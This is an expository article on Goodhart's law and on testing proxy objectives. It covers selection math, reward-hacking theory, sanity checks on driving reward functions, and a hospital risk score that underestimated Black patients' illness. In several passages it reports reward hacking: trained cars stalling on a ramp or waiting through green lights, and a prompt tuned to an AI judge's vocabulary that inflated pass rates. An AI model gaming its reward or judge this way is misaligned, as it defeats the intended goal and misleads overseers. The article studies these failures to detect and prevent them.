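# Testing and overseeing proxy objectives in systems that optimise

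## Proxy objectives and why optimisation separates them from the goal

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people set a system to increase because they cannot measure what they really want. Schools raise test scores as a proxy for education, governments raise GDP as a proxy for welfare, and university departments count papers. Neth gives these and several other examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Proxies are often the only practical way to make decisions, but the harder a system searches for high scores, the less reliably a high score indicates that people are getting what they wanted. Past some point, what they wanted may get worse. Economists encountered this problem in monetary policy, and machine learning researchers call it reward hacking.

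A person who wants to be healthier buys a watch that gives a daily score of one point for every thousand steps and two for every hour of sleep. Health is the intended goal, meaning what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. The score is the proxy. The numbers one and two are the objective weights, which set how much each component counts in a combined score. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for options that score well. Under light pressure, the wearer takes the stairs and goes to bed earlier, which improves both health and the score. Under heavy pressure, the wearer walks on an injured knee and gives up swimming because it earns no steps. Putting the watch on a dog would raise the score further without improving the wearer's health.

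In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now quote the short version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can stop being informative while the goal continues to improve, so neither wording quite amounts to a claim that pursuing the measure does harm. Much of the theory is about when pursuing a measure harms the goal and when it only makes the measure uninformative.

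### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism operates whenever the measure is imperfect, because selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors in the candidates' favour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone and gets players who are less exceptional at basketball than they are at being tall. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to allow for, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the scores in advance.

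In the extremal mechanism, the search moves outside the range in which people checked the proxy. An anemometer may read correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so the relation between measured wind and storm damage fails in the strongest storms. A fitted formula can fail the same way even with perfect instruments, because the analyst drops terms that are small across the observed data and selection then moves to cases where those terms are large. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same failure in language models, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score once outputs move far enough from familiar ones.

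The causal mechanism arises when an optimiser acts on a correlation between the measure and the goal. Windmills placed using a map of wind speeds slow the wind, and enough of them make the map inaccurate. Sometimes the measure and the goal merely share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a trained scorer may treat length as a sign of quality; selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers of the same quality, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out.

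The adversarial mechanism requires other people or agents with their own aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. Even without a payment, an agent who knows which measure a regulator will use can steer towards cases that score well on it and also serve the agent's own aims.

### The best of 100 options

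A numerical example illustrates the regressional mechanism. Suppose each option's goal value G follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy is G plus an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the option with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Goal value and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the option's expected goal value is about 1.8.

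| Options searched | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected goal value | Expected goal value with a perfect measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Treating the proxy score as the goal overstates the result twofold in every row, but searching further never makes the result worse. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that, if ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, a share ρ² of the gain in proxy score is real and the rest is noise. Here ρ is 0.71, so half the gain is real. More search increases the real gain and the noise in the same proportion, so only a better measure can raise the real share.

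Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign". For a normal goal and a normal error with variances a and b and covariance c, they show that the expected goal value of options scoring above a high threshold m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which in the example is m/2. They state the result for goals that vary more than the error, which ensures that a + c is positive whatever the covariance. They also found that, among the top scorers, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises, even though the average goal value keeps increasing. A tester who checks only whether the proxy still ranks the top scorers correctly could therefore wrongly conclude that it has failed.

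### When the goal falls

The goal value does not fall in that model, but it can if some errors are far larger than a normal distribution would plausibly produce. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a scoring fault worth 100 extra points, regardless of its goal value, and everything else stays the same. A search over ten options nearly always misses the fault, and the winner's expected goal value is still about 1.1. With 100 options it is 1.6. With 1,000 options, the search has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty option, which then wins, and the expected goal value drops to about 1.0. With 10,000 options it is still only 1.1, because the search is effectively choosing among about ten faulty options, while the winning proxy score is above 100. A tester who inspected 100 options at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no fault.

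The general version concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of taking an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of an ordinary goal value and a heavy-tailed error is enormous, the error is nearly always the reason. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, raising the threshold on the proxy eventually returns the expected goal value to its average without selection. If the independent error is light-tailed enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value instead grows without bound. Kwa and colleagues also sampled two reward models for language systems and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, although they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

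El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the expected goal value and then sharply lowers it. This happened in the case they plotted even though proxy and goal had a correlation above 0.9999 across all options. They offer a rough limit on selectiveness for errors of this kind. A correlation of 0.9 allows selection down to about the top half, while picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example, picking the top 1% with a correlation of 0.71 did no harm. A tester can therefore tell little about safety from a correlation over ordinary options without also knowing something about the rare large errors. The paper also gives an extreme case in which the error has a heavier tail where the goal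 is worse. Selection then drives the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every goal value.

Optimising a proxy that omits some features of the goal can lower the goal even when no randomness is involved. Neth examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, in which a proxy counts only some of the things that matter and all of them compete for limited resources. Suppose the goal is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can go below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x. Starting from x = y = 3, where the goal is 6, there are enough unused resources for x to rise to about 3.6 without lowering y, which brings the goal to 6.6. After that, any increase in x reduces y by a larger amount, and the search ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with the goal at 4.25. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*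 also measured a rise followed by a decline in language systems.

Whether the final state is worse depends on the starting point. From x = y = 2, where the goal is 4, the same final state is an improvement. Under Neth's condition for harm, maximising the proxy leads to a worse state than today's if the proxy leaves out some feature that is not at its minimum today, and if every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The model does not cover how soon this happens.

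### Proxies that no search can turn against the goal

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when there can be a proxy whose optimisation never makes the true objective worse. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a reward function, a rule that scores what it does. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are "unhackable", and raising expected reward under the proxy can never lower it under the true function.

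The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set stays in it when its action probabilities change slightly in any direction. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank every policy in the set identically or one of them gives all the policies the same value. The set of all policies meets the condition. So do the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which means that excluding bad or erratic policies does not avoid this restriction.

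A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less. Value under the proxy reward and value under the true reward are therefore both linear functions of these discounted visit frequencies. Unless the two functions have parallel contour lines, any region of this space with some volume contains two points that the functions rank in opposite orders.

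By contrast, if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in what they visit, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, but one that rewards only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. Wrong weights can also be harmless. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses a preference. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

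Other proxies can still be useful. The theorem establishes whether a badly ordered pair exists, which is weak evidence about what a search will find. In the best-of-100 example, the proxy misorders a quarter of random pairs of options, yet the goal still rises. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a trivial loss like a disaster. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, even though a search on the proxy is very unlikely to reach them.

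*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition of hacking, in which the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. The amount of optimisation pressure also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But under mild conditions, if people constrain the agent's capabilities enough, some proxy with only a little information about the goal will improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

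### Kinds of error and kinds of pressure

Neth distinguishes proxies that leave features out, proxies that include the right features in too simple a form (such as an unweighted sum when the true weights are unknown), and proxies built from different features that merely correlate with the goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort errors similarly, with examples from road traffic. Giving acceleration too little weight relative to commuting time is a misweighting. Measuring congestion by average speed when commuting time is what matters is an "ontological" error. Monitoring speed only on highways, which pushes traffic jams onto local streets, is an error of scope.

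In one study of nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, five lowered the true reward. Four of the nine were misweightings, and only one of those lowered it, but nine proxies are far too few to rank the kinds of error by danger. Some errors do no damage. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant still ranks every outcome correctly, even though all its values are wrong.

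Training and best-of-n selection apply different kinds of optimisation pressure. Training changes a model's parameters and can make a behaviour common even if the original model almost never showed it. In one of the traffic simulations, small models learned to merge a car onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept average speed high and left its passengers stuck. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. It can return only answers the model already produces, which limits how far behaviour moves. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an optimised policy has moved from its starting point, and for the best of 100 it cannot exceed about 3.6. A small divergence does not guarantee that the proxy still tracks the goal, since the proxy's worst error may lie close to the starting point.

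People can also edit a model's standing instructions. Wahi reports that a prompt change adopting vocabulary that an AI judge favoured raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Breeders and institutions that rank people apply selection pressure over many rounds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, where each generation descends from the options selected before it. The best-of-100 calculation assumes a fixed pool, but each round of selection changes a herd, so weights that suited the first animals may not suit their descendants.

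Testing a proxy before use and overseeing it during repeated use are separate tasks. A test compares the proxy's scores with the best available evidence about the goal, preferably on options as extreme as those the search will produce. Oversight has to track how the optimised system affects its surroundings, and someone needs the authority to change the weights or stop the system.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case in which good test results did not carry over to real use. They scored 100,000 candidate recommendation algorithms with a test that underestimated how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with real performance, but the algorithm with the top test score achieved only 986 in real use, while the best candidate would have achieved 56,539. Repairing the test is also part of oversight, but it changes the problem because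 the next round of optimisation responds to the repaired version. Neth suggests optimising for a while, stopping if performance on the goal starts to fall, then building a better proxy and starting again. This does not require measuring the goal exactly, but someone must be able to tell, without consulting the proxy, whether things are getting better or worse.

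## Driving rewards: checking a formula before any training

The easiest way to test a proxy, which requires no optimisation, is to describe a few outcomes, calculate the score the formula gives each one, and check whether the scores rank the outcomes as people would. Self-driving cars suit this test because almost everyone agrees that a safe arrival is better than staying parked, and that staying parked is better than a crash.

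Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test and several others on published reward functions. A driving reward function usually adds up several terms at each time step, such as points for speed and a penalty for hitting something, and the total over a trip is the trip's return. The team collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected autonomous driving venues. They studied ten of these closely, chosen arbitrarily by their own account. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, its discount on later rewards, its time step and the conditions that end a trip, so the team had to write to the researchers for missing details.

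They proposed eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a reason to look more closely.

| Check | What counts as failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | The formula pays for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards; 2 more arguably did |
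| Preference order | The formula ranks a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | The formula accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars earn reward through a pattern of bad driving | No catastrophic case; one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the score | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
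| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the formula until the trained car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Designers shape rewards by adding terms for intermediate behaviour, because the outcome of a drive comes too late to teach an untrained system much. The rewards in the 13 papers encouraged behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such behaviour usually accompanies good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. To shape rewards safely, a designer can assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long drive these additions cancel, except for an amount that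 depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them discussed a guarantee of this kind or separated the shaping terms from the rest of the reward. Shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the usual terms.

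Knox and colleagues may have found no spectacular loopholes because designers had already noticed them through trial and error and patched the formula. But a formula tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and amount of training used in the tuning. The team suspects that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a formula, which puts it under more optimisation pressure than the trials did.

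### A crash against a parked car

For the preference test, Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten formulas (collisions were impossible in the tenth paper's task), and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

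One of the seven formulas came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The formula gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. On a 1 km route, the safe trip scored 1,003 points, the crash 501 and the parked car 0. Another formula gave the crash 175 points and the parked car −3,711, largely because it subtracted points for every moment the car spent below its desired speed.

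A penalty that looks severe can still fail, because its effect depends on what else the formula rewards. If the formula gives one point per metre, a car makes up for a 100-point crash penalty by driving 100 metres.

### How much risk a formula accepts

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low bar, since a formula can clear it and still favour very dangerous driving. The indifference test measures how dangerous. Let A be a crash, B not driving and C a safe trip, and let G be the return that the formula gives each of them. The test finds the probability p of a safe trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

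G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)). Suppose staying parked scores 0, a safe trip +10 and a crash −100. Then p is 100/110, or about 0.91, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven. If each trip is 10 km, that threshold is about one crash per 110 km. Knox and colleagues count a crash as half a trip, which lowers the distance to 105 km.

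The same calculation for the two published formulas that passed the preference test gives these figures:

| Formula | Crash | Parked | Safe trip | p | Trip length | Distance per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | −100 | 0 | 10 | 0.91 | 10 km | 105 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.96 | 40 m | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 20 m | 0.11 km |

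(The study's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its value of p follows from −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

The human benchmark is an estimated collision rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. It is the police-reported rate for that age group multiplied by 37, an estimate of the extra risk at or above a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08. All nine formulas allow a higher collision rate, and even the strictest allows one 2,000 times as high, which puts the benchmark at roughly 2,000 km per collision. To match the benchmark, the worked example's crash penalty would have to rise about 20-fold, from 100 to about 2,000.

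This comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, and a simulated task consisting of one intersection is presumably more hazardous per kilometre than ordinary driving. One of the nine formulas was for a racing video game, which the team says nobody should hold to real-world standards. The results also depend on the assumed duration. The crowd formula applies a penalty every tenth of a second, so its parked car scores −120 only because the calculation stops after two minutes. Allowing four minutes would lower the distance per crash from 1.02 km to about 0.42 km. Still, none of these problems is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

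The best argument for a low crash penalty is that a car crashes constantly when it starts learning, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to set off. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They object to keeping the penalty small, because how well a car drives doesn't change how bad a crash is.

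Many designers have kept the crash penalty small anyway. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained a driving planner on a deliberately simple reward. The car earns up to 100 points for completing the route, and a collision ends the trip and deducts one point. They kept the collision penalty low so that the car would start driving. A crash halfway therefore earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the formula fails the preference test. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision deducts between 0 and 3 points, plus a tenth of the speed. Even with the maximum penalty, a crash at 10 metres per second loses only 4 points, so four safe trips offset one crash, leaving aside the smaller terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses similarly small penalties, but varies them at random to simulate different kinds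 of driver, so they are not really estimates of how bad a crash is.

The simple reward worked even though it failed the test. Jaeger and colleagues report that their planner scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark that multiplies route completion by penalties for infractions, 42 points more than Roach, an older planner with a more complicated reward. A safe trip still earns the most under their formula, and a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. But the test does show where the formula gives little protection. With 99% of the route complete, a car that crashes loses only 2 points out of 100, so it has little reason to drive the last stretch carefully.

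### Distance from a reference reward

Checking a handful of outcomes leaves the rest of the formula untested. If a trusted reference reward exists, a tester can compare the formula with it across thousands of situations, again without training anything. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other does not work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing which outcomes are preferred.

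*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure called EPIC that ignores such differences. It removes any potential-based shaping from both functions, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

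Training a policy on the proxy and watching how the policy behaves can miss faults that this comparison catches. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks A first, C second and B third. The trained system goes to A, so the fault doesn't show until A becomes unreachable and the system goes to C instead of B.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Regret is the reward, measured by the reference, that a system loses by following the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the reference. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a constant K, which has to be large if the best policies often visit transitions that are rare in the sample. Sampling every transition equally guarantees that K is finite, but K can still be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 10 actions,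 that is 10 million, which may make the limit too loose to be reassuring.

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of measures with stronger guarantees. These also ignore changes that move reward among the possible next states without altering its average. They set both upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees that optimising the proxy cannot do much harm, and a large one guarantees that it could. The upper limit covers every pair of policies, whereas EPIC's covers only optimal ones. Unlike EPIC, however, STARC requires the environment's transition rules. Some such requirement is unavoidable, because no distance can set a lower limit on regret in every environment. For example, if the car's actions had no effect on the next state, even a terrible reward would be harmless. The guarantee for a driving reward therefore depends on the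 accuracy of the tester's model of traffic.

Both measures also need a reference reward, and there is seldom a good one outside benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, trains a policy on it and revises it. Even with the benchmark's own reward as the reference, the paper found almost no correlation between a reward's EPIC distance and the rank of its trained policy (−0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks). Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC did predict training success. One possible reason for the difference is that the new rewards were already fairly close to the reference. On the first set of tasks, their average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards. EPIC might be able to reject nonsensical rewards but not to rank reasonable ones. The later study also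 sampled transitions only from competent policies, which is narrower coverage than Gleave and colleagues recommend.

Some of the reference rewards were themselves poor. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A proxy at distance zero from such a reference would have the same faults.

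### Whether the checks help designers

If there is no reference reward, a formula can be checked against people's rankings of a few trips. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned the preference test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the formula and a person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total. In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, for an expected return of 4. The formula ranks this gamble above staying parked, but the team expects people to prefer staying parked. The formula and people would then agree on five of the six pairs, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The indifference test detects the same fault, because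 the formula prefers the gamble whenever the chance of arriving safely is above 50/60, or 0.83, and here it is 0.9.

The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so a formula that penalises crashes too little can score as high as one that only puts two nearly identical trips in the wrong order. A designer who sees only a coefficient of 0.67 cannot tell which error the formula makes.

Even so, the score seems to help. In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Looking at the formulas alone, they picked the reward function that trained the better policy 65% of the time. With the score they did so 93% of the time, and with an added plot of the rankings 95%. They also took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant,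 and the timing excluded the time spent ranking the 12 example trajectories.

Choosing between two finished formulas is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see 15 pairs of trajectories, the return each trajectory earned under their current weights, and an expert's preferences. Six participants also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Their final rewards trained policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five participants, and they reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, participants appeared to benefit from seeing the coefficient even though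 they already had the information needed to work it out. The work remained laborious, as those who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The team then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient.

Automated reward designers can use the same check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a method called CARD, which keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and trains on a new reward only if it scores the successful trajectories above the failed ones. In the benchmark, CARD used about a tenth as much training as the other methods and performed somewhat worse. It also tried one reward per round while the others tried eight, so the result does not isolate the effect of the check.

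### Disagreements and outcomes nobody listed

All of these tests rely on judgements that people share, and there are few of those beyond crashes and safe arrivals. Suppose a formula rewards the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second car, but a passenger might reasonably disagree, depending on where halfway is. The route-completion reward in *CaRL* has the same property. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money, which would at least put the terms in a common unit, though somebody would still have to defend each price. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a trip were worth $20, one expected death would offset the value of 580,000 trips.

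The other limit is that a tester can score only the outcomes that someone has thought of. Roach's reward function scored the car on how closely it matched a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned to sit through green lights, because the lights in the simulator were mostly red and waiting for the next red was an easy way to collect reward. A designer who had thought of this could have caught it with a few lines of arithmetic, by comparing the return with and without the wait, but people discovered it by watching a trained car. Software can help find some of the outcomes that designers miss. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a search for revealing test roads found a nearly empty one on which the car crashed.

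## A hospital risk score: comparing candidate targets on patient records

The designer of a driving reward assigns a value to each outcome, so a tester can check the formula with arithmetic. In a risk score, the equivalent choice is the target, the quantity the model learns to predict, and testing that choice requires records of real people.

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and the proxy was the total cost of each patient's care in the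 following year. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

Cost was a conventional target. Insurers record it reliably, and saving money was part of the programmes' purpose. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and developers then assume that those patients will cost the most. The study tested only the second assumption.

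### Equal scores, unequal illness

The team had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. For each patient and year, they could see the score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and the costs, diagnoses and laboratory results that followed. They also knew the algorithm's target. Outside researchers rarely get all this information, because most developers keep their algorithms secret.

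A risk score R is calibrated across Black and white patients for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, or E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]. When tested, the hospital risk score was close to calibrated for cost but clearly not for illness.

| Outcome among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
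| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Physical measurements showed the same gap. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe anaemia and diabetes. Based on earlier studies of diabetes, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

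The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge need because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, their care cost $1,801 less per year. If each condition led to $2,500 of care in one group and $2,000 in another, a perfectly accurate prediction of $10,000 would correspond to four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Better cost prediction cannot close that gap. Neither can excluding race from the inputs, which the algorithm already did.

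Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several reasons for the difference in spending. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, even when insured. Trust and discrimination may matter too. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. The records show that spending and illness diverge, but not how much each cause contributes.

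To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated a score with no such gap. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. In the simulation, the team compared a white patient above that line with a Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

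A real score would probably fall short of the simulated result. The simulation used patients' actual illness in the year in question, which no model can know in advance. It also made swaps in one direction only, so a very sick white patient below the cutoff never displaced anyone.

### Three targets, three groups of patients

The team then trained three models of their own in the same way, each on a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

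| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between targets. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how similarly the models performed, but the differences are not trivial. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions reduces captured costs by about a quarter, increases captured illness by about 40%, and nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

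Evidence about how the programmes work counts against using total cost as the target. They work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies could reasonably choose avoidable cost, and one that wants to manage chronic disease could choose the number of conditions.

Doctors did little to correct the original score, although the hospital asked them to consider every patient above the 55th percentile. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Drawing patients at random from each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black and had 3.4% of the conditions. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band would have raised those figures to 26.9% and 6.4%. This comparison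 is a little unfair to the doctors, since eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

The researchers first contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same problem: by one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from past records, and at publication the two sides were still planning to add better health measures to a later version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered other developers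 free help.

### A procedure for use before deployment

A hospital or developer could run the same comparison before a score affects any patient:

1. List the quantities in the records that could reasonably stand in for the goal.
2. Train a model on each one, with the same patients, inputs and method, and hold some patients back.
3. Rank the held-back patients with each model, fill the number of places the programme really has, and compare who gets in.
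4. At equal scores, compare groups of patients on a measure that no model had as its target, such as blood pressure or blood sugar.

The last step matters because every model looks good when judged against its own target. But it requires testers to know each patient's race, even if the model never uses that information, and it reveals gaps only between groups they thought to compare.

The comparison may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested the same three targets on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reported that its method could still identify the least biased one.

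However, the list of candidate targets can be long. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that if several targets each have merit, any combination of their predictions is arguably reasonable. The developer's index was one such combination. Somebody then has to choose the weights. The US lung allocation system sets its own through consultation, simulation and monitoring.

### Advice on targets, and a complication

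Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for organisations that use such tools. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes its main advice, to focus on what an algorithm predicts rather than on the variables it uses. According to the playbook, algorithms with the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* turned this point into a standard question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

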